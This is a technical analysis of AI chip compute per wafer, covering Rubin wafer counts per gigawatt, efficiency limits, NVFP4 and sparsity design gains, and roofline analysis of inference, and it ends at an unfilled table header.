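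Growth in computing efficiency slowed at about the time Dennard scaling ended. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that efficiency doubled every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000 (59% a year) and every 2.7 years after that (29% a year).

### The physical limit for CMOS

Physics sets a minimum for the energy of an irreversible operation. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. A practical transistor needs 10 to 100 times more to hold a bit reliably, and it also has to charge its wires. Ho and colleagues estimate the lowest achievable energy per 4-bit operation as the sum of the two costs:

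energy per operation = switches × energy per switch + wires × length × capacitance per metre × V²

They give each quantity a range:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Transistor switches, and wires charged, per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Wire capacitance | one-tenth of today's value to today's value |
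| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

With each input set to the geometric midpoint of its range, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation, which gives roughly 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. A simulation that draws inputs at random from their ranges gives a lower central estimate, 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, and one standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction.

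To compare this with the H100, Ho and colleagues assume that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, because a simple multiplier's size grows with the square of the number of bits. The limit is then 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, or about 200 times the H100's efficiency. Chips would reach that limit around 2038, about 16 years after the H100, if efficiency grew 40% a year, or around 2043 if it grew 29% a year.

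Real chips gain less than 16-fold from shorter numbers. In NVFP4, a Rubin die is 8.75 times as fast as in BF16 and reaches 15 to 19 teraFLOP/s per watt. The efficiency limit measured directly in 4-bit operations is still 240 to 310 times higher, so Rubin is no closer to it than the H100 was in the paper's 16-bit comparison.

The voltage range is probably the most debatable assumption. Some engineers think practical chips need at least 0.5 volts. With the other quantities at the middle of their ranges, a 0.5-volt minimum would lower the limit by a factor of about 2.6. The estimate also covers only conventional digital chips that keep memory and logic separate and lose the energy of each charge as heat. Reversible circuits, which recover some of that energy, could in principle do better but would require a very different design.

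A wafer might never benefit from the full 200-fold improvement in efficiency. Transistors switch more slowly at low voltage, so a chip near the efficiency limit would use little power per square millimetre and might provide less compute per wafer than a hotter, less efficient chip.

### Checking the wafers needed for a gigawatt

In March 2026, Patel said that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity filled with Rubin systems needs about 55,000 3 nm wafers, along with 6,000 5 nm wafers and 170,000 memory wafers. Patel's ceiling of 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year by 2030 builds on these figures. The 3 nm count is possible to check from the power of a rack, which Chu and colleagues put at 180 to 220 kW:

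- 1,000,000 kW ÷ 180 kW = 5,556 racks
- 5,556 racks × 72 packages = 400,000 GPUs
- 400,000 GPUs × 2 compute dies = 800,000 dies
- 800,000 ÷ (56 dies per wafer × 67% die yield × 97% packaging yield) = 22,000 wafers

With 220 kW racks, the result is 18,000 wafers. The GPU count agrees with a figure NVIDIA gave at the Hot Chips conference. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for a 100-megawatt site, at the sparse 4-bit rate. Dividing by 50 petaFLOP/s per GPU gives 40,000 GPUs, or 400,000 per gigawatt.

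Low yield alone can't explain the gap. At a 50% yield, the bottom of Epoch AI's range for advanced nodes, the GPU dies would require 29,500 wafers. Yield would have to be 27% for them to require 55,000.

The rest of the system also uses 3 nm silicon. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, list the Vera CPU, the NVLink 6 switches that connect the GPUs within a rack, the switches between racks, and the signal processors in optical cables. NVIDIA doesn't publish the areas of most of these chips, so the estimates below lean towards the high side:

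| 3 nm wafers per gigawatt | Large dies yield 67% | Large dies yield 50% |
|---|---|---|
| GPU compute dies | 22,000 | 29,500 |
| Input/output dies in the GPU package | 3,400 | 3,400 |
| CPUs | 7,400 | 10,000 |
| NVLink switches | 5,300 | 7,100 |
| Switches between racks | 1,700 | 2,200 |
| Optical signal processors | 4,300 | 4,300 |
| **Total** | 44,000 | 56,500 |

The CPU estimate uses transistor counts. A Vera CPU has 227 billion transistors and serves two GPUs of 336 billion each, so the CPUs need about a third as much silicon as the GPUs. Each rack has 36 NVLink switches, and the table counts each as a single die at the reticle limit. For the network between racks, the table assumes three layers of switches and optical processors of 100 square mm. The input/output dies take up 200 square mm, as in the earlier example. If TSMC makes them on a 5 nm process, they belong in Patel's separate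 count of 6,000 wafers.

CPUs, switches and network chips therefore account for about 19,000 wafers at the higher yield. The total can reach Patel's figure only if it includes every component, yields are near 50% and racks are at the lower power setting. With 220 kW racks, the totals fall to 36,000 and 46,000.

The table's totals also depend on what the gigawatt covers. Epoch AI estimates that GPUs account for about 40% of the power used in AI data centres. If that held for a Rubin site and the gigawatt covered everything on it, the site could power only about 220,000 GPUs at 1,800 W each, and the table's totals would fall to between 25,000 and 31,000 wafers.

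Chiam and colleagues calculate that 25% of the 437,000 3 nm wafers planned for smartphones in 2026 could make about 700,000 Rubin GPUs instead. That is 6.4 GPUs per wafer, close to the 7.3 implied by Patel's figure with 400,000 GPUs. But the two estimates are not independent, because both come from SemiAnalysis.

The bank UBS estimates fewer wafers. According to Deep News' *TSMC Reaps Huge Gains from AI Infrastructure Boom* (2025), UBS estimates that a gigawatt of Blackwell Ultra requires 3,500 wafers a month: 2,300 for GPUs, 500 for CPUs and 700 for network chips. If the gigawatt takes a year to build, which would explain the monthly rate, the total is 42,000 wafers. GPUs would account for 27,600 of these, close to the 28,300 given by the calculation above for 140 kW Blackwell racks. For NVIDIA's platforms in general, UBS estimates 2,000 to 4,000 wafers a month, or 24,000 to 48,000 a year.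 It also expects TSMC to earn about $1.1 billion per gigawatt of Blackwell Ultra or Rubin. At $20,000 each, Patel's 55,000 wafers would account for that whole amount, leaving nothing for packaging.

A reasonable range for a gigawatt of Rubin racks is 35,000 to 55,000 3 nm wafers, roughly half of them for GPU compute dies. At 4 petaFLOP/s each, 400,000 GPUs provide 1.6 million petaFLOP/s in BF16, or 73 petaFLOP/s per wafer if only the 22,000 GPU wafers are counted. Counting the 44,000 to 55,000 wafers for the whole system lowers this to 29 to 36 petaFLOP/s per wafer. Blackwell Ultra provides about 31 by the UBS count, so Rubin's extra CPUs and switches may have offset most of its 16-bit gain per leading-edge wafer.

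## How accelerator design raises compute per wafer

NVIDIA made the P100 (2016) and the V100 (2017) on closely related processes, yet the V100 does 4.4 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per square millimetre. A better design can therefore raise compute per wafer without a new node. Designers have done this with shorter number formats, instructions that each do more work, circuits that skip multiplications by zero, and dies with more area for matrix arithmetic.

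These methods explain much of the growth in peak speed since 2012. But some of them can raise speed only once, and others helped because new nodes kept supplying more transistors.

### Why short numbers need less silicon

A chip multiplies binary numbers much as people do long multiplication on paper. It multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, then adds up the results. Two 8-bit numbers need 64 one-digit products, and two 32-bit numbers need 1,024. An adder needs only one small circuit per digit. Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, has published figures for a 45 nm process, which appear in Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*:

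| Circuit | Energy per operation, picojoules | Area, square micrometres |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer multiplier | 0.2 | 282 |
| 32-bit integer multiplier | 3.1 | 3,495 |
| 8-bit integer adder | 0.03 | 36 |
| 32-bit integer adder | 0.1 | 137 |
| 16-bit floating-point multiplier | 1.1 | 1,640 |
| 32-bit floating-point multiplier | 3.7 | 7,700 |
| 16-bit floating-point adder | 0.4 | 1,360 |
| 32-bit floating-point adder | 0.9 | 4,184 |

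Making integers four times as long increases a multiplier's area 12-fold and its energy 16-fold, but an adder's area and energy less than fourfold.

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its size, and a significand that holds its digits. The chip multiplies the significands and only adds the exponents, so the multiplier's area depends largely on the length of the significand and grows roughly with its square. The significand is 24 bits long in the standard 32-bit format, 8 in BF16, 4 in the usual FP8 format and 2 in NVFP4. An NVFP4 multiplier should therefore need about a sixteenth of the area of a BF16 one.

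Halving the number of bits in each value usually only doubles a chip's speed, because the wires and registers that carry the values shrink in proportion to the number of bits, not its square. Tensor cores also add up the products in a 32-bit format, however short the inputs are (NVIDIA, *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, 2025).

### Matrix instructions

Before a processor can multiply anything, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. Dally puts this overhead at 30 picojoules on a 45 nm GPU, while a single 16-bit multiply-add takes only 1.5. An instruction that performs many multiply-adds spreads the overhead over all of them:

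| Instruction | Multiply-adds | Arithmetic, picojoules | Total per multiply-add, picojoules | Overhead as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single 16-bit multiply-add | 1 | 1.5 | 31.5 | 95% |
| Four-element dot product | 4 | 6 | 9 | 83% |
| 16-bit matrix multiplication | about 64 | 110 | 2.2 | 21% |
| 8-bit integer matrix multiplication | about 512 | 160 | 0.4 | 16% |

The last two counts are estimates from the energy figures, and 64 is also the number of multiply-adds needed to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices. By these figures, the 16-bit matrix instruction cuts the energy per multiply-add 14-fold. It also reduces data traffic, because the two matrices contain 32 numbers, whereas 64 separate multiplications would need 128 inputs.

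NVIDIA introduced matrix instructions for tensor cores with the V100 and has relied on these cores increasingly since. For every ordinary 32-bit operation, the V100 can do 8 matrix operations in a 16-bit format, the H100 can do 15, and the B200 and Rubin can each do 31. This shift is limited because AI models also need other kinds of arithmetic. Huawei added a second vector unit to each core of its Ascend 910B, probably because a single one was slowing down the matrix unit, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In Rubin, NVIDIA quadrupled Blackwell's rate for 16-bit exponentials, which attention requires, so that computing them would not delay the faster tensor cores.

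### Block scaling in NVFP4

A 4-bit number in NVFP4 can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. Real weights and activations (the intermediate results inside a model) vary far more widely, so the format stores a shared scale for every block of 16 numbers. Taking just four numbers for simplicity, a block might contain 0.2, −0.55, 1.2 and 3:

1. The largest value, 3, should become 6, so the scale is 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5.
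2. Dividing each number by 0.5 gives 0.4, −1.1, 2.4 and 6.
3. Rounding to the nearest allowed value gives 0.5, −1, 2 and 6.
4. Multiplying by the scale gives 0.25, −0.5, 1 and 3.

The largest number keeps its exact value, and the others are off by 9% to 25%. If the last number were 30 instead of 3, the scale would be 5, and the other three would all round to zero. Small blocks help because each outlier then affects fewer numbers.

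NVFP4 stores each block's scale as an 8-bit floating-point number and adds one 32-bit scale for the whole matrix. The block scales bring the storage to 4.5 bits per number. MXFP4, an industry standard, uses blocks of 32 and needs only 4.25 bits per number. But its scales must be powers of two, so it often can't scale a block's values to fill the full range up to 6.

### Sparsity

Dally (2022), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, called it "surprisingly difficult" to get a real energy saving from skipping multiplications by zero, because the overhead of handling irregular patterns can easily exceed the arithmetic saved. NVIDIA's 2:4 sparsity avoids irregular patterns, but developers had to prune and retrain their models to use it on weights, and nobody did, according to Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*.

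Rubin doesn't require retraining the model because it drops the two lowest of every four attention scores while the model runs. The model converts scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score, so low scores often get little of the total weight. If the four scores are 5, 1, 4 and 0, dropping the 1 and the 0 removes under 2% of the group's total weight, but if all four are equal, dropping two removes half.

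It is still uncertain how much this sparsity reduces accuracy in practice. In July 2026, Ibarra and colleagues wrote that NVIDIA had published no accuracy data. ServeTheHome reports that a month later, at the Hot Chips conference, NVIDIA showed benchmark results for a Qwen3.5 language model in which sparse NVFP4 scored close to the dense version. NVIDIA also said that most models would need no changes. Because NVIDIA ran these tests itself, Rubin's 43% higher sparse rate is for now best treated as a possible extra gain for inference.

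### Dally's accounting

Dally calculated in 2023 that the speed of a single NVIDIA GPU had grown 1,000-fold in ten years. The starting point is the K20X of 2012, with 3.94 trillion 32-bit operations per second, and the end point is the H100, with 4,000 trillion sparse 8-bit operations. Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, extended the comparison to the B200's 20,000 trillion sparse 4-bit operations, a 5,000-fold gain in twelve years. Dally splits the gains as follows:

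| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16× | 32× |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Process (28 nm to the N5 family) | 2.5× | 3× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| Die size | not listed | 2× |
| **Product** | 1,000× | 4,800× |
| **Product without die size** | 1,000× | 2,400× |
| **Product without die size or sparsity** | 500× | 1,200× |

Compute per wafer should exclude gains from larger total die area. Dally's factor of 2 covers the B200's second die but not the growth of each die. NVIDIA's flagship 28 nm die measured about 552 square millimetres, so the H100 has 1.5 times as much logic silicon and the B200 about three times as much. Dividing the full 5,000-fold gain by three gives a gain of roughly 1,700-fold per square millimetre, or 850-fold with dense rates. For the H100, the gain per square millimetre is about 340-fold with dense rates.

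The small factor for process probably reflects the lower energy of each operation. It can't represent the increase in the number of transistors, because density rose 3.8-fold between the V100 and the H100 alone, and the V100 was already on a newer process than the K20X.

One way to test Dally's split is to compare the chips on ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The H100 reaches 67 teraFLOP/s, 17 times the K20X's speed. Switching the H100 to dense FP8 on its tensor cores adds a factor of 30, and sparsity adds a factor of 2, so the total gain is again about 1,000×. In this calculation, formats and matrix instructions account for 30×, compared with 200× in Dally's, and everything else accounts for 17×. Because that 17× includes a larger die, more power and better circuits as well as the process, it overstates the node's contribution, while Dally's 2.5× probably understates it.

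The matrix units also needed the extra transistors. The H100 can do about 270,000 16-bit multiply-adds per clock cycle. At Dally's 45 nm figures, each needs a multiplier and an adder with a combined area of 3,000 square micrometres. Together they would cover 811 square millimetres, almost exactly the area of the whole H100 die, leaving no room for memory or control circuits, and the arithmetic alone would use about 740 watts. Real tensor cores save area by sharing some of their adding circuits, and the K20X's 28 nm process was denser than 45 nm, but NVIDIA clearly could not have built an H100 in 2012 even if it had had the idea.

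### Design gains within one process family

The step from the P100 to the V100 is the best evidence that design can raise compute per wafer. Dally lists both chips at 300 watts. Ordinary 32-bit speed rose from 10.6 to 15 teraFLOP/s, a slightly larger proportional increase than that in die area, so NVIDIA got the 4.4-fold gain in 16-bit arithmetic without sacrificing performance in other arithmetic or using more power.

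The H100 and B200 offer a more recent comparison, since both use processes in the N5 family. A B200 die is 26% faster in BF16 and FP8, but it also has 30% more transistors. Dividing speed by transistor count separates the two effects:

| Dense teraFLOP/s per billion transistors | V100 | A100 | H100 | B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 5.9 | 5.8 | 12.4 | 12.0 | 11.9 |
| FP8 | – | – | 25 | 24 | 52 |
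| NVFP4 | – | – | – | 48 | 104 |

In 16-bit arithmetic, speed per transistor has risen only once since the V100. It doubled with the H100, partly because of a higher clock speed and more power. From the H100 to the B200, it did not rise in any format that both chips support. NVIDIA fit more transistors on the die and used less energy per operation, but the only other gain in peak speed came from adding a 4-bit format.

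Rubin has twice Blackwell's FP8 speed per transistor, mainly because each multiprocessor does twice as much FP8 work per cycle. Design changes can still raise speed without a shorter number format, but these improvements come irregularly.

### Huawei's newer designs on 7 nm

Export controls have kept Huawei on 7 nm-class processes, so its chips show how much compute a newer design can get from an older node. The Ascend 910C, its leading chip of 2025, delivers 780 teraFLOP/s in BF16 from two compute dies, according to *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* (Tom's Hardware). Epoch AI puts the dies at about 665 square mm each. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (SemiAnalysis) reports that TSMC made the vast majority of them on its 7 nm process, which makes the A100 a fair comparison.

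| | A100 | Ascend 910 | Ascend 910C | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2020 | 2019 | 2025 | 2022 |
| TSMC process | 7 nm | 7 nm | mostly 7 nm | 4N |
| Compute die, square mm | 826 | 456 | about 665 | 814 |
| 16-bit teraFLOP/s per die | 312 | 320 | 390 | 989 |
| **TeraFLOP/s per square mm** | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 1.21 |

Per square millimetre, the 910C is 1.55 times as fast as the A100 and about half as fast as the H100. Its lead over the A100 is somewhat inflated, because CSET found that Huawei began counting vector operations in its peak ratings with the 910B. CSET's breakdown implies that these operations make up about 10% of the 910B's figure. If the same is true of the 910C, then without them it is 1.4 times as fast as the A100 per square millimetre.

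Huawei's original Ascend 910 of 2019 does even better, with 1.9 times the A100's speed per square millimetre. Huawei put its input/output circuits on a separate 16 nm die and gave the compute die little on-chip memory. The later 910B's largest cache is six times as big, which takes up area but helps the chip get closer to its peak speed. The original matched the A100 in its specifications but fell short of it in practice, according to CSET. Huawei's advantage over the A100 therefore seems to come less from six years of progress than from what its chips leave off the die.

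Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* shows that the Ascend 950 of 2026 adds FP8 and a 4-bit format, which the 910C lacked. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) find that the process used by the chip's Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, matches the density of TSMC's N6. Each of the chip's two 400 square mm dies delivers 500 FP8 teraFLOP/s, or 1.25 per square millimetre. That equals the H100's BF16 rate per square millimetre, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers roughly made up for the older process.

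Weighting each rate by its number of bits removes this effect. TPP per square millimetre is 9.4 for the 910C, 10 for the 950 and 19.4 for the H100. The first product with the 950 may not reach 10. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026) lists it at 1.56 petaFLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic, 22% below the roadmap's figure. A better designer might still do more on 7 nm, since NVIDIA has more experience and better software than Huawei. A die with the A100's transistor count and the H100's speed per transistor would reach 670 teraFLOP/s, if it could get enough power.

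### Training and inference in 4 bits

The growth in 4-bit peak speed helps only if developers can use the format. Inference is the easier case, because a developer can convert a finished model and check the result. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's report on two of its open models, compares 16-bit (BF16) and 4-bit (NVFP4) versions on agentic, coding and reasoning tests. The 4-bit version scored 0.1 points lower on average across eleven of these tests. The largest drop was on Terminal-Bench, from 24.4 to 22.1.

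Training is harder because it consists of a vast number of tiny corrections to the weights, and rounding can wipe them out or bias them. NVIDIA's 2025 paper describes the recipe that most later work builds on:

- Matrix multiplications in most layers use NVFP4, but about 15% of these layers, mainly at the end of the network, stay in a longer format. So do attention, the master copy of the weights and several other parts.
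- A Hadamard transform, a kind of rotation, spreads each outlier over its neighbours before rounding.
- Weights share scales across 16-by-16 blocks, so that they have the same values in the forward and backward passes of training.
- Gradients (the signals that determine the corrections) use stochastic rounding. A value of 2.4, for example, rounds to 3 in 40% of cases and to 2 in the rest, so the average is right.

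Loss, the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, is a sensitive way to compare formats:

| Model | Training data, tokens | Extra loss in NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion parameters | 10 trillion | under 1% for most of the run, then about 1.5%, against FP8 |
| 8 billion | 1 trillion | under 1.2%, against BF16 |
| 30 billion, 3 billion active at a time | 1 trillion | under 0.81%, against BF16 |
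| 550 billion, 55 billion active | 20 trillion | under 0.4%, against BF16 |

The 12-billion-parameter model comes from the original paper. It scored 62.58% on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, against 62.62% for the FP8 version, but fell almost three points behind in coding, which NVIDIA suspects was noise. The next two models come from *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026), which used an improved recipe. The 0.4% for the largest model, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), is an approximation because NVIDIA did not train a full BF16 copy. Instead, it switched to BF16 at three points and compared the loss over the next 74 billion tokens. Training later became unstable, and switching to BF16 did not help, which suggests that the 4-bit format was not the cause.

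The gap seems to shrink as models grow. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) also found this, with under 1% extra loss at 3 billion active parameters and under 0.6% at 8 billion. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA tried switching to an 8-bit format late in training, which improved the loss but not benchmark scores.

Other researchers broadly confirm that the method works, though they disagree about which parts are necessary. In tests on models of up to 7 billion parameters, *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) measured a gap of 0.94% with NVIDIA's recipe and 0.59% with an added correction. Cim, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware*, used the coarser MXFP4 format on an 8-billion-parameter model. Training failed once they calculated the weight gradients in 4 bits. Fixed rotations solved the problem, but stochastic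 rounding and randomised rotations did not.

The main dispute is whether some layers need formats longer than 4 bits. Agrusa and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model became unstable after 300 billion tokens if every layer used NVFP4. In *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining*, Hu, Luschi and Balanca (2026) trained a model of the same size with all its eligible layers in 4 bits and got a lower loss than with NVIDIA's recipe. Their scale format has a wider range than NVFP4's, and Rubin's tensor cores also accept it. However, their run ended at 189 billion tokens, before the point where the other model became unstable.

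These layers matter because they take up a disproportionate amount of time. On Rubin, NVFP4 is 8.75 times as fast as BF16 at peak. If 15% of the matrix work stays in BF16, the speedup over BF16 is:

1 ÷ (0.15 + 0.85 ÷ 8.75) = 4.0

That is slightly slower than doing all of it in FP8, which would be 4.4 times as fast as BF16. Keeping the 15% in FP8 instead makes it 7.6 times as fast as BF16, or 1.7 times the FP8 rate. On existing hardware, Hu and colleagues measured a 21% increase in training speed from removing the rotations and the BF16 layers together.

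The higher loss from NVFP4 training also offsets part of its gain. If ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 11%, making up for a 0.4% gap in loss would take 8% more compute, and a 1.5% gap would take 35% more. That would reduce the 1.7-fold advantage over FP8 to between 1.3 and 1.6, so counting NVFP4 training as a doubling of compute per wafer overstates the gain.

### Why the number of bits can't keep halving

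NVIDIA's fastest format went from 32 bits to 4 in three halvings. Only two more are possible, to 2 bits and then to 1, and each would be worth less than the last. The adding circuits are one reason. This example uses Dally's 45 nm areas and assumes that a multiplier shrinks fourfold with each halving while a 32-bit integer adder collects the results:

| Input length | Multiplier, square micrometres | Adder, square micrometres | Units per area, compared with the row above |
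|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1,128 | 137 | |
| 8 bits | 282 | 137 | 3.0× |
| 4 bits | 71 | 137 | 2.0× |
| 2 bits | 18 | 137 | 1.3× |

Accuracy also limits the use of formats below 4 bits. NVFP4 can represent 15 distinct values, while a 2-bit format can represent at most four and a 1-bit format two. Smaller blocks would improve accuracy, but each block needs its own scale, which takes up storage. With blocks of 16, the scale adds half a bit per number, which is 11% of the storage in a 4-bit format and 33% in a 1-bit format.

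Rubin's 3-bit mode does not continue the trend either, because it adds nothing to peak compute per wafer. It stores each weight as a 3-bit index into a table of eight FP8 values, and each block of 512 weights has its own table. Including the tables, each weight takes 3.125 bits. Ibarra and colleagues explain that the tensor core looks up the value and then multiplies in FP8, so the mode saves memory and data traffic but runs at half the peak rate of NVFP4.

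Dally favours logarithmic numbers, which turn multiplication into addition. In a 4-bit example, their largest rounding error is 9%, compared with 13% for a floating-point format of the same length. Adding them is harder, though, because the chip has to convert them first.

### What specialised chips could add

A chip that only runs AI models, or even a single model, does not need all the circuits of a GPU. Such a chip could save a great deal of energy compared with an ordinary processor. In Dally's example, an ARM core uses 250 picojoules per instruction, while a 16-bit addition takes only 0.03 picojoules. But GPUs already achieve most of these savings through matrix instructions. Overhead accounts for 16–21% of the energy, so removing all of it would improve efficiency by a factor of 1.2 to 1.3. Dally therefore considers GPUs about "as efficient as dedicated accelerators" (quoted by Merritt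 in *Heeding Huang’s Law*). Dally works for a GPU company, but the energy figures support his claim for matrix arithmetic.

An NVIDIA research chip shows why efficiency and compute per wafer can diverge. This small 4-bit accelerator, made on TSMC's 5 nm process, reaches 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt at its lowest voltage, compared with about 8 for the B200. If it runs at its lowest clock speed, 152 MHz, at that voltage, it does only about 2 trillion operations per second per square millimetre, a third of the B200's rate. At its top speed of 1,760 MHz, it would do about four times as many per square millimetre as the B200, but it lacks the memory connections and links that a product needs.

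The Ascend 910's lead over the A100 is a more realistic guide to how much area a chip can save by leaving out features. On that basis, the gain is at most 1.9-fold, and Rubin already has part of it because its input/output circuits are on separate dies. NVIDIA is also hedging by selling racks of a specialised inference chip alongside Rubin, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026).

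Specialisation is risky because AI models change faster than chips. NVIDIA's Nemotron models, for instance, replace many attention layers with a mechanism called Mamba, which a chip hard-wired for attention could not run. A specialised chip that is 1.5 times as fast per wafer as a GPU also does less work per wafer overall if it is in use less than two-thirds as much of the time.

The remaining design gains might be roughly 1.3× from halving the number format once more, 1.4× from sparsity in inference, and 1.2× to 1.9× from specialisation. If all three succeeded, they would raise compute per wafer by a factor of 2.2 to 3.5. Dally is more optimistic and expects another tenfold gain in efficiency from sparsity, number formats and improved data movement. Even that would be much smaller than the 400-fold gain since 2012 that Dally attributes to number formats and complex instructions.

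## From peak compute to useful work

Chips fall well short of their peak rates because the tensor cores often have to wait for data. Utilisation is the share of the peak that goes into useful arithmetic:

useful compute per wafer = peak compute per wafer × utilisation

Dean assumes 40% utilisation for training, at which a wafer of H100s with a 16-bit peak of 40 petaFLOP/s does 16 petaFLOP/s of useful work. Useful compute per wafer grows at the same rate as peak compute unless utilisation changes, in which case the growth in peak compute must be multiplied by the ratio of new to old utilisation. For example, if peak compute per wafer grows 1.45-fold while utilisation falls from 40% to 35%, useful compute grows by 1.45 × 0.875, or 1.27-fold.

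A single utilisation percentage works tolerably for training but not for text generation, where utilisation on the same chip can range from a fraction of a percent to tens of percent.

### The roofline model

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it reads from or writes to memory. The roofline model uses it to estimate the highest speed a program can reach:

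attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of peak FLOP/s and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

Memory bandwidth limits throughput at low arithmetic intensity, so throughput rises with intensity until it reaches the tensor cores' peak, then stays flat. It levels off where intensity equals peak FLOP/s divided by bandwidth. For a Rubin package in FP8, that is (17.5 × 10^15) ÷ (22 × 10^12), or about 795 operations per byte.

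A hypothetical model has 100 billion parameters, stored at one byte each on a single Rubin package. Processing each token (a word or part of a word) takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition.

Processing a prompt of 8,000 tokens takes 2 × 10^11 × 8,000, or 1.6 × 10^15 operations, which take 91 milliseconds at the peak rate. The chip can handle all the tokens together, so it reads the 100 GB of parameters only once, which takes 4.5 milliseconds at 22 terabytes per second. The intensity is 16,000 operations per byte, so the tensor cores limit the speed. Training is similar, because it also handles thousands of tokens at once.

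The model writes its answer one token at a time because each token depends on the one before it. Generating one token for one user takes 11 microseconds of arithmetic, but the chip must also read all 100 GB. The intensity is 2 operations per byte, which limits the speed to 44 teraFLOP/s, a quarter of one percent of the peak. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* also puts small-batch generation at one or two operations per byte.

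Serving many users together helps, because one reading of the parameters then produces a token for each of them. But each user also has a KV cache, the stored intermediate results for the text so far, and the chip has to read every cache separately. If each cache takes 1 GB:

| Users at once | GB read per step | Milliseconds per step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total | Share of FP8 peak |
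|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 4.6 | 218 | 218 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 110 | 5.0 | 200 | 2,000 | 2% |
| 100 | 200 | 9.1 | 110 | 11,000 | 13% |
| 188 | 288 | 13.1 | 76 | 14,400 | 16% |

The package's 288 GB of memory is full at 188 users. Even with unlimited memory capacity, utilisation could not exceed 25%, because each extra user adds 200 billion operations and 1 GB of reading, or 200 operations per byte. Doubling this chip's FP8 rate would therefore not increase its text output.

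For token generation, bandwidth per wafer is a better guide than FLOP/s per wafer. The table uses bandwidth figures from NVIDIA and SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, with 40 working dies per wafer:

| | H100 | B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terabytes per second per package | 3.35 | 8 | 22 |
| **Terabytes per second per wafer** | 134 | 160 | 440 |
| BF16 operations per byte where the limits meet | 295 | 313 | 182 |
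| FP8 operations per byte where the limits meet | 591 | 625 | 795 |

Bandwidth per wafer grew 3.3-fold from the H100 to Rubin, compared with 2-fold for BF16 compute and 4.4-fold for FP8 compute. If Rubin's bandwidth is instead the 19.2 terabytes per second in NVIDIA's current specifications, the gain in bandwidth per wafer is 2.9-fold and the generation speeds in the example would be 13% lower.

Wing calculates that low-precision compute grew at least 56-fold from the A100 to Rubin, while memory bandwidth grew 11-fold. The 56-fold figure matches a comparison of 8-bit integer throughput on the A100 with 4-bit floating-point throughput on Rubin. In BF16 the gain is 13-fold, so much of the widening gap between compute and bandwidth comes from shorter number formats. Shorter formats also reduce the bytes per parameter, which partly offsets the gap.

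### Rubin against GB300 in practice

In July 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave published early inference results for a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack. The rack ran DeepSeek R1, a language model with 671 billion parameters, on prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. Ibarra and colleagues compared these results with their own measurements, from the same month, of a GB300 rack, which has 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs. Their measure, output tokens per second per megawatt of utility power, covers both the GPUs that process prompts and those that generate answers.

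Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300 at speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user, and about four times as many at around 200. At 300 it produced 5.4 times as many, but the GB300 was at the end of its range there.

A per-megawatt gain can be converted to a gain per logic wafer:

tokens per wafer = tokens per megawatt × megawatts per GPU × GPUs per wafer

The power per GPU follows from Ibarra and colleagues' cost figures. A Rubin GPU costs $3.57 an hour, and at 350 tokens per second per user, a million tokens cost $4.18. The GPU therefore produces 3.57 ÷ 4.18 = 0.85 million tokens an hour, or 237 a second. At the same speed per user, the rack produces 70,703 tokens per second per megawatt, which implies 3.4 kilowatts per GPU. The same method gives roughly 2.4 kilowatts for the GB300, though from rounded ratios. Each Rubin GPU uses about 1.4 times as much power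 as a GB300 GPU. Since both packages contain two dies of about the same size, the gain per wafer of GPU dies is 1.4 times the gain per megawatt.

Rubin systems also need more CPUs and switches. On the wafer estimates given earlier for a gigawatt of each system, Rubin uses 1.35 to 1.7 times as many leading-edge wafers per GPU, which roughly cancels the adjustment for power:

| Tokens per second per user | Gain per megawatt | Gain per wafer of GPU dies | Gain per leading-edge wafer, whole system |
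|---|---|---|---|
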